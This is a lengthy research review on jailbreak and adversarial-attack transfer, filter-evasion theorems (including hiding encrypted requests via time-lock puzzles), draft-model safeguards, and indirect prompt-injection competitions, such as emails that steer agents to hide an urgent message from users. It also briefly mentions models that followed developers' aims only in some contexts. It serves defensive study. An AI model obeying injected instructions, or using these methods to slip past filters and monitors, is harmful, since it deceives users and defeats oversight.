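One explanation for transfer is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language, but the refusals don't extend to the same requests in odd formats or with nonsense attached. If developers train on similar examples, their models will have similar gaps, and a prompt that works on one model will often work on another.

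The other explanation is that models trained on similar text represent prompts in similar ways, with similar flaws. A disguised request might be close to harmless requests inside every model, whatever safety training each developer adds later. Angell, Brinkmann and He favour this view in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026). In the 2025 version of the paper, they wrote that jailbreaks are "not merely" a failure of safety training to generalise. The 2026 abstract goes further by attributing transfer to similar representations rather than treating it as a by-product of safety training.

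Several findings point towards safety training, however. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate conversations that included replies from the finished chat model. The resulting model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, but GCG found effective suffixes against it within the first few steps, far sooner than against the chat model. Both models share the same base and refuse plain requests about equally well, so their different safety training is the obvious explanation. The uneven rates that Xu and colleagues found also look like gaps in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted one published method 99% of the time and another only about 20% of the time.

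The main evidence for shared representations is that Angell and colleagues could use harmless prompts, which shouldn't trigger refusals, to predict transfer, and could increase transfer without copying the target's refusals. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) reports that a vector derived from one class of jailbreaks could be used to make other classes less effective, which suggests that very different jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism inside a model. But safety training could have created that mechanism, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

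Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, as is gradient alignment between image classifiers, so it can't explain why suffixes transferred much better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than the other way. The obvious missing factor is how well each model's safeguards work. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which removed this asymmetry from their results.

Two models' representations can also be similar in one sense but not another. By the rotation argument of Gupta and colleagues, every prompt could have the same nearest neighbours in two models, yet attacks on one model's representations could fail on the other's. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of their paper, argues that text jailbreaks still transfer because text enters models through a shared tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Images don't, and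 image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer. This explanation can't be quite right, since Zou and colleagues found that suffixes transferred between models that split text into completely different tokens. Those models share the text itself rather than a tokenizer, and perhaps they also represent its meaning similarly.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying safety training and representations independently. One set of models would start from the same base model and receive safety training on different kinds of unusual input. A second set would start from unrelated base models and receive identical safety training.

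| | If gaps in safety training cause transfer | If shared representations cause transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different safety training | Jailbreaks transfer only where the gaps overlap | Jailbreaks transfer widely |
| Different base models, same safety training | Jailbreaks transfer widely | Jailbreaks transfer only between models with similar representations |

None of these studies ran this experiment. Its results would be hard to interpret if safety training changed the representations a lot, so researchers would have to measure similarity before and after that training. They would also need to report each direction of transfer separately, sample the same number of replies from each model, and subtract the success rate of the requests without a jailbreak. Otherwise, a weakly protected target could look like one that shares the source's flaws.

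Both explanations may well be partly right. A model's safety training could fail to cover a disguised request because the model represents it much like a harmless one. But the two explanations favor different defenses. Gaps in training are a reason to train on a wider range of inputs, and some developers' progress suggests that this can help. Angell and colleagues conclude from the similarity results that training the model isn't enough, and recommend separate filters outside it.

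## Whether a filter can catch an attack that fools every model

No filter within the defender's resource limits can catch a transferable attack as formally defined, because the definition requires the attack to be undetectable. Real attacks may not meet that requirement. The case for filtering them assumes that attack inputs differ from ordinary ones, that a program that uses little compute can detect the difference, and that the difference persists when the attacker knows how the filter works.

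### Statistical tests for adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that attack inputs must differ from ordinary ones, for much the same reason that Alice's batches must in the formal definition. Otherwise, an accurate classifier would label nearly all the attack inputs correctly. A suitable statistical test will therefore detect the difference given enough samples.

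This argument supports only the premise that a difference exists. It doesn't limit how many samples or how much computing the test needs, so Grosse and colleagues had to investigate that by experiment. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a test that looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between two sets of inputs. On handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for the test to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

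This kind of test works on a whole batch of inputs and can't identify which ones are adversarial. To detect individual adversarial inputs, the researchers added an extra category to the classifier and trained it to put adversarial examples there. The classifier caught over 80% of them on two of the three datasets. On the third it caught few, but attackers needed perturbations 150% larger to fool it.

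Most of the attacks in these experiments were simple, such as the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and little effort went into making any of them avoid the detector. According to a footnote in the paper, attacks that use more thorough optimisation get past it.

### Ten detectors defeated

That concession refers to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which defeated ten detectors from seven then-recent papers. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack.

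The extra category caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered digits. But an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average perturbation had to grow by only 10%. The attacker with partial knowledge relied on transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained one protected classifier on half of the digits, attacked it, and tested the resulting images on a second protected classifier trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations 4% larger than the same experiment required without any defence. A detector is also a trained model, so attacks can transfer between detectors as they do between classifiers.

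The batch test also found no significant difference between ordinary and adversarial inputs in sets of 100 digits, or even in sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In theory, maximum mean discrepancy always reveals a difference if there is one, but computing it exactly is infeasible, so researchers use a faster approximation. We would expect this failure if the difference exists but takes a lot of computation to detect. The failure doesn't prove this, because some other fast test might have worked.

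Some of the differences that detectors relied on were accidents of the dataset. In unmodified images of digits, the pixels near the border are almost always exactly black, and typical attacks make them slightly brighter. One detector worked on digits because of this and failed on colour photographs, which have no such border. An attacker who knows about the border can avoid changing those pixels. Another detector measured how typical an image's internal representation was of the category the network assigned. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial version of a photograph as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

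Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it, and would have seemed a fairly good defence if they had stopped there. They had to reformulate the attack to get past it.

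### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers kept publishing detectors despite these results, partly because detecting an attack seemed much easier than classifying the altered input correctly. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely related.

Take a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. Call it robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. We can use it to build a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier does the following:

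1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

This classifier is right whenever the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, $x'$, but that image can't be far from $x$:

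$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector never gives a wrong label within this distance, and it didn't reject $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct. A detector that withstands changes of 8 steps per pixel therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of 4. By the same reasoning, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

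Turning a detector into a robust classifier requires a search through the images near the input, which can be extremely slow. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up to 4 steps either way, there are about $10^{2{,}900}$ images to consider. Cleverer searches exist, but none is guaranteed to work efficiently on a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector, even on a task where robust classification takes an enormous amount of computing, because the detector would imply only that a very slow robust classifier exists.

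Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprise, because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and nobody knew how to make image classifiers much more robust by using more computation. (The later experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer weaken this argument somewhat, at least for language models.) The theorem can therefore be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One reported 75% accuracy under attack, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best real one reached 30%. Another reported good results on digits for perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another category, so an attacker could have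 swapped one digit for another.

Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier kept 39% accuracy under changes of up to 4 steps per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% at 8 steps.

### A theorem about prompt filters

Tramèr's proof relies on a distance between inputs, so it doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, which can be any text. The main theoretical result about filters for language models is in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026). It concerns the premise that a program that uses little compute can find the difference. A prompt filter has to check every message, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion weights, far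 fewer than the largest chatbots.

The formal version is in the paper's first edition, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Let $M$ be any language model, and let $G$ be any source of harmless prompts with enough variety. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, there is a modified model $M'$ and an efficient prompt generator $G'$ with these properties:

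- When $G'$ disguises a harmful request, $M'$ responds almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the request itself.
- On nearly all ordinary prompts from $G$, $M'$ behaves exactly like $M$.
- No filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can tell the disguised requests from ordinary prompts by more than a small margin.

"Much faster" means that if $M$ takes about $t$ steps per token, the filter takes fewer than about $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, for some constant $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were ½ and $t$ were $10^{12}$, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a million steps. A filter a hundredth of the model's size would take about $10^{10}$ steps and wouldn't be covered. Ball and colleagues present today's small filters as examples of the asymmetry, but the theorem may require a much wider gap in compute than the one between these filters and the models they protect.

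### Messages that take time to open

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. Anyone can make the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra processors don't speed it up.

A toy version starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The sequence goes 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and the tenth number is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 1,024, and number theory lets the maker replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With a number hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find the two factors, and the puzzle can require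 billions of squarings, while the maker's shortcut still takes almost no time.

Odd-looking numbers in a prompt would attract attention, so $G'$ hides the puzzle in the wording. The attacker generates the prompt with a language model, but replaces the random numbers that normally decide each word with the puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. These look random to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other from $G$. $M'$ recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. $G$ needs variety for this to work, because if it produced only ten different prompts, the choice among them could carry little more than three bits.

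Rewriting suspicious prompts instead of blocking them doesn't always destroy the hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that the message can survive any kind of edit that a suitable text watermark can survive. They also prove that when a model cooperates with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one, even a filter more powerful than the model fails as long as it can't break the encryption.

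### Filters on the model's replies

The theorem about prompts does not rule out a filter on the replies, which could still stop the answer because $M'$ responds to the hidden request in plain language.

Ball and colleagues have a companion theorem about such output filters, which is stronger in that it covers filters that run for longer than the model. Here the model hides the locked message in its own reply. Whether the reply is harmful depends on a measure that represents what eventually happens in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, and it may take far more computing than either has. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

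The paper acknowledges that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in a reply. In the proof, a reply counts as harmful because of a message locked inside it by a puzzle, so the definition of harm is made to fit the puzzle. A user could in principle work on the puzzle for longer than the filter did and unlock dangerous instructions. But the result doesn't apply to instructions that a user can read directly, which most jailbreaks aim to get.

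### Is the model too contrived?

No developer is known to have built a chatbot that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and solves them. If filters fail only for such an unusual model, the theorem might have little relevance to real chatbots.

Ball and colleagues reply that a filter from outside has to work without knowledge of the model's internals, and therefore for every model. One counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. This is a good answer for a regulator who has to rely on a filter around an untrusted developer's model, but it is less relevant to a company that filters prompts for a model it trained itself. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, say that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have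 Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues also reply that flaws which look artificial in theory have caused real damage. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The theft is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence about language models, and many theoretical flaws never lead to an attack. Ball and colleagues also cite experiments in which models followed their developers' aims only in some contexts. Those models behaved strategically, but they didn't decode hidden requests.

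The most relevant evidence comes from their own tests and a related study by Fairoze and others, who disguised requests with simple codes that a capable model can undo. Disguised requests got past two small filters more often than undisguised ones in nearly every case, and several commercial chatbots decoded and answered them. So real models can sometimes decode requests that their filters can't, even when nobody designed them to be deceived. However, these codes are much weaker than time-lock puzzles, because a slightly larger filter could undo them and a simple program could detect that the text is encoded.

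### Filters that see inside the model

Both theorems are about filters that see only text. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model, plus access to the model's weights and architecture. They prove that much weaker filters without that access can fail, but not that filters with it would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but add that such a filter might itself be open to attack and would raise the same question of whether it can be trusted.

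A filter that reads the model's internal representations may need little computation of its own, because it can use the results of the model's computation. In the proof, $M'$ has to recover the harmful request before it can answer, so the request appears in readable form in its internal state. A small program that looked in the right place could find it there, even though no small program could find it in the prompt. The refusal direction described earlier is a simple example of an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. But nobody has proved that every model must have such a signal, and a model built to deceive might keep the request in a form the filter can't interpret.

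### Using transfer to detect jailbreaks

Transfer usually helps attackers, but it could also help a defender. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a tiny one, the defender can try each prompt on the tiny model first. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind in 2026.

A draft model with about 130 million weights writes 20 replies to the incoming prompt. Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion weights, then judges each reply together with the prompt. The safeguard blocks the prompt if the filter finds more than 15% of the replies unsafe (at least four of the 20), and otherwise passes it to the large model. Nobody reads the draft replies, so it doesn't matter that they are poor. Harmless prompts almost never lead to unsafe drafts, so the threshold can be low, and the jailbreak doesn't have to transfer reliably to the draft model.

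Cai and colleagues tested the safeguard on jailbreaks made for three large models. They compared the better of two draft models with Llama Guard 2 run on the prompt alone.

| | Result with draft replies |
|---|---|
| Reduction in missed jailbreaks, GCG suffixes | 57% |
| Reduction in missed jailbreaks, AutoDAN prompts | 7.74% |
| Average reduction | 32.4% |
| Harmless prompts accepted | 98%, the same as without drafts |
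| Time to block a jailbreak | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, against 0.3 to 0.4 without drafts |

The drafts help little against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts by repeatedly changing and selecting them, though they help more on average. Llama Guard 2 missed 28.4% of the AutoDAN prompts made for Llama 3 when it read the prompt alone, and cutting that rate by 7.74% would still leave about 26%. The safeguard's main advantage is over filters that have to wait for the large model's full reply, a wait of over 300 seconds in the slowest case. On average it also missed fewer jailbreaks than those filters, though this varied greatly between attacks and models.

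The false-alarm rate is probably higher than 2%. A separate analysis in the paper gives a 5% false-alarm rate at a threshold of 20%, and a higher threshold should cause fewer false alarms. The harmless prompts were also ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, which are an easier test than, for example, a nurse's question about overdoses. Even at 2%, if one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, the safeguard blocks about 20 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it could catch.

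It is also unclear how much of this is transfer. One of the two draft models, OPT-125M, is a text predictor with no safety training, so a jailbreak has no safeguards to defeat. The model might respond just as unsafely to the undisguised request. In that case, the drafts would still help the filter by revealing the disguised request, but this wouldn't depend on two models sharing a weakness.

### An attacker who knows about the draft model

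The safeguard stops working if a prompt jailbreaks the large target model but gets harmless replies from the small draft model. Cai and colleagues write down the objective an attacker would have to optimise, which rewards harmful output from the target and penalises it from the draft model. They argue that this objective is difficult to optimise because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test this.

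The argument applies only to attacks that use both models' gradients to choose tokens. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't need gradients, and neither does a language model that rewrites prompts by trial and error. The history of image detectors is another reason for doubt, because several looked strong until someone designed an attack against them.

Many jailbreak prompts fail to transfer to small models even when nobody has tried to prevent the transfer. With one draft reply per prompt, up to 88% of GCG suffixes worked on both the large and the small model. For most pairs of models, fewer than 20% of AutoDAN prompts worked on both, though some of the rest may have failed on the large model too. The draft model is also far weaker than the model it protects, and Ball and colleagues exploit this gap. If a request takes some skill to decode, the large model may understand it while the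 draft model produces harmless nonsense. The safeguard therefore works best against jailbreaks that rely on crude weaknesses, and more capable target models give attackers more ways to avoid it.

### Attacks that are easy to notice

Most known attacks fail the undetectability condition. A statistical test could often detect adversarial images from the one-step attack in batches of 50. Adversarial images of digits can also be detected when their border isn't quite black. Carlini and Wagner's attack on colour photographs evaded every test they tried when the attacker knew about the test, but nobody has proved that it would evade every test that takes little compute.

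GCG suffixes are easy to notice because they are mostly nonsense. A filter can measure a prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. In some of Cai and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter missed fewer jailbreaks than the draft-model safeguard did, but it also blocked 12% of harmless prompts. An attack can therefore fail the undetectability condition even if no practical filter exists. For example, if a test flags 80% of attacks and 12% of ordinary prompts, the attack is far from undetectable, but few companies would use a filter that blocks so many harmless prompts.

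Universal attacks have a further weakness, because a filter can compare many inputs. If an attacker adds the same suffix to hundreds of requests, a program can find the repeated string without interpreting the requests. A universal perturbation of photographs may also be detectable, since averaging many altered images tends to cancel out the pictures and leave the perturbation.

Readable jailbreaks such as AutoDAN's don't have these flaws, and perplexity filters often miss them. But they usually still contain a recognisable harmful request, and requests for help with a bomb are rare in ordinary traffic. A capable enough filter could use that difference to catch them, although it would also have to let through similar questions from chemistry students and novelists. To remove the difference completely, an attacker would have to hide the request itself, as Ball and colleagues do in their proof,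 and would need a model that can find the hidden request.

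## What transfer means for deployed classifiers and AI agents

Keeping a model's weights private prevents attackers from computing its gradients, but if attacks transfer, this protects the model much less than it seems to, because an attacker can prepare the attack on another model and send only the result. A single attack could also work against many products at once. Both conclusions depend on how often attacks transfer to commercial systems, and measured rates range from 0% to about 90%.

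### Commercial image classifiers

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and others attacked commercial digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They trained source models on the classifiers' answers and used those models to alter digits. The classifiers misclassified most of the altered digits. That same year, the Clarifai.com test described earlier gave similar evidence for photographs.

In *StyLess* (2023), researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the network ResNet-50, then uploaded them to Google Cloud Vision, which labels pictures. An existing attack changed the service's top label on 75.6% of the photographs, and an improved version did so on 85.2%. The researchers knew nothing about the architecture, training data or defences of Google's model. However, a changed top label isn't always a mistake, because many of the service's labels overlap. A photograph relabelled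 from "dog" to "companion dog" may still be labelled correctly.

Targeted attacks on the same service work less well. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) compares two ways of using ResNet-50 to make images intended to get a chosen category from Google's service. Neither method changed any pixel by more than 16 steps on the 255-step scale. An attack counted as successful if the chosen category, or a label close to it, was among the ten labels returned.

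| Chosen category | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 61% | 25% |
| Street sign | 47% | 26% |
| Goose | 37% | 4% |
| Grey owl | 24% | 0% |
| Parachute | 23% | 4% |

The new method averages about 38%, even though the scoring rule counts "dog" as a match for "bulldog". In the laboratory benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one targeted attack exceeded that rate on every ordinary target network. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also reports that Google's service was much harder to fool with targeted attacks than the models researchers had usually studied. The paper suggests that source and target models use different parts of an image to recognize a category. Its proposed attack therefore puts evidence for the chosen category in every part of the image, and it improved on older attacks.

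*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) covers more services, with tests on four leading commercial platforms. The researchers tried 180 combinations of attack components on two tasks, recognising objects and classifying people's gender. On average the attacks did poorly, and some conclusions from laboratory experiments did not hold on the commercial platforms. But certain settings succeeded consistently, including, for recognising objects, the relatively simple one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. This fits the laboratory result, described earlier, that the one-step attack transferred better than its iterative version.

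Transfer attacks can have a poor average success rate over 180 settings and still succeed 85% of the time with one good setting. The average is what an attacker would expect from picking a setting at random, but a real attacker can read the papers and pick a good one. Keeping a model's weights private therefore gives little protection against someone who only needs the service to return a different label. It seems to help more against someone who needs a particular label, though better attacks have been reducing that advantage.

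### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails, editing files or clicking buttons on a web page. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system, since sending the victim an email may be enough.

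*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people used these injections to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with support from several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

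In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. The reply matters because few users read the long log of an agent's actions.

The participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and count every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

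A model can also be seriously vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Participants didn't need the models' weights. They wrote text, watched what the agent did and tried again, so keeping the weights secret did not protect the closed models. The Claude and GPT models still resisted attacks better than most others, but Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. General ability correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

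Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how often an agent fails in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed these rates. The organisers also switched off the extra filters that some companies put around their models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

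### Which attacks carried over

To measure transfer, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran each one once on every model that could take it. They added two models that had not been in the competition. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success rate on other models |
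|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had already worked on, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This makes the first row of the table more striking, because attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on some other models about as often as one might expect them to succeed again on Opus itself.

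The same fact slightly affects the overall figures, because the organisers included each model's own attacks in its total. Of the whole set, 2.5% of attacks, or about 67, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If at least 22 of these were among the 44 that had already worked on it, then at most 45 of the other 2,635 attacks, or 1.7%, transferred to it. The highest rate was 53% of the whole set, for Qwen3 VL 235B.

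Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all built on one template that tells the agent it is inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they succeeded against 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Because a single participant submitted all 63, this group is the clearest evidence that one discovery can affect many products. The success counts for two other developers' models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, also rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely.

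The results for this group are still weaker than "works on 9 models and 21 scenarios" might suggest. There are 189 combinations of model and scenario, and the 63 successes cover at most a third of them. The template also needed small changes from case to case.

The organisers warn that a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. They also warn that participants could move freely between models and adapt an attack that had worked on one for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates. This could matter most for Claude Opus 4.5. If participants tended to try attacks on it that had already worked elsewhere, the 44 that beat it would transfer well partly because they had been chosen for that reason. Some differences between models are probably real, though, since most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers.

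The organisers considered whether attacks had transferred when deciding which to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model, and shared the others only with the developers concerned and the two government institutes.

### Why attacks on stronger models carry over more often

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness, which other models share. Results on a benchmark of web agents show the same pattern and suggest a simpler explanation.

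In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They paired each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 hidden messages, which gave 630 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site. GPT-5 did so in 13% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%.

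Of the attacks that fooled GPT-5, 88.8% also fooled DeepSeek-R1. In the other direction, only 26.0% transferred. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The counts behind these percentages are 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5, 273 that fooled DeepSeek-R1, and 71 that fooled both:

$$\frac{71}{80} = 88.8\%, \qquad \frac{71}{273} = 26.0\%.$$

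Both fractions have the same numerator, so they differ only because their denominators differ. When two models are tested on the same attacks, the transfer rate is always higher from the model that fails less often to the one that fails more often, unless no attack fools both. Even if every attack that fooled GPT-5 had also fooled DeepSeek-R1, the rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80/273, or 29.3%. The asymmetry is therefore not evidence of what kind of weakness each attack exploits.

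Only 17% of the attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, but the model also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks without an attack, so the low success rate may partly reflect its limited ability. The attacks that did succeed transferred to the other five models at rates of 57% to 78%, which suggests that attacks on a model can transfer widely even if its safety training isn't especially strong.

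The overlap itself is more informative. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would share about

$$\frac{80 \times 273}{630} \approx 35$$

attacks by chance, and they actually share 71. Part of the excess comes from the design of the attacks. Buttons were far more effective than links, accounting for 77 of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 that fooled DeepSeek-R1. If half of the 630 cases used buttons, this alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. The position of the hidden message matters too. On the copy of LinkedIn, messages in a person's "About" section succeeded more than half of the time, while messages in a random post succeeded at most 4% of the time. An attack may therefore transfer simply because it is somewhere that any agent would read with care, even if the agents have no particular flaw in common.

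Differences in difficulty could also produce much of the asymmetry in the competition, since an attack that beats the hardest model will usually beat easier ones. But those attacks were harder to find. At the average rates, a success took about 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who wanted to attack only Gemini, and could test on it, would do better to develop the attack on Gemini. Developing an attack on the most robust model makes sense for an attacker who can't test on the target, or who wants to reach users of many agents with one email.

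### Three filters that miss the same attacks

Shared weaknesses also affect a common defence, which is to put several safeguards in a row. Suppose that three filters each miss 5% of attacks, and an attack has to get past all of them. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 0.0125%, one attack in 8,000. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get through, and the second and third filters add nothing. The two answers differ by a factor of 400, although each filter's own test results are identical in both cases.

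Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that no filter catches 1% of attacks, and that the filters' other misses are independent. If each filter still misses 5% in total, about 1.01% of attacks get past all three, 80 times as many as if all misses were independent. Almost all of these belong to the shared 1%. An attacker who discovers what the shared attacks have in common can send only those and succeed every time.

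Extra filters also block more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and these mistakes are independent, together they block 5.9%. In the worst case, the filters all miss the same attacks but wrongly block different harmless requests, so using three causes more false alarms than using one without stopping more attacks.

Language models' errors on ordinary test questions are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantial, and higher for more accurate models and for models with characteristics in common. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Filters bought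 from different companies may therefore still tend to make the same errors.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have received only about 23% of the choices. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

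Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

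None of these questions was an attack, and a filter makes a simpler decision than a model answering a legal question. The web-agent benchmark gives more direct evidence about errors under attack. Of its 630 attacks, 12.7% succeeded against GPT-5 and 20.3% against Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the failures had been independent, about 16 attacks would have succeeded against both models, but 72 did. A system that failed only when both models failed would therefore have failed on 11.4% of the attacks, not much below GPT-5's own rate.

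A company that wants to know what a second filter adds should test it on the attacks that got past the first. If it catches only 10% of those, it removes 10% of the remaining risk, even if it catches 95% of attacks when tested alone.

### How laboratories test for universal jailbreaks

AI developers' own tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, by which they mean one method that works for many harmful requests on one model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes these from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets through only requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic's classifiers (the filters around the model) are set to block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it.

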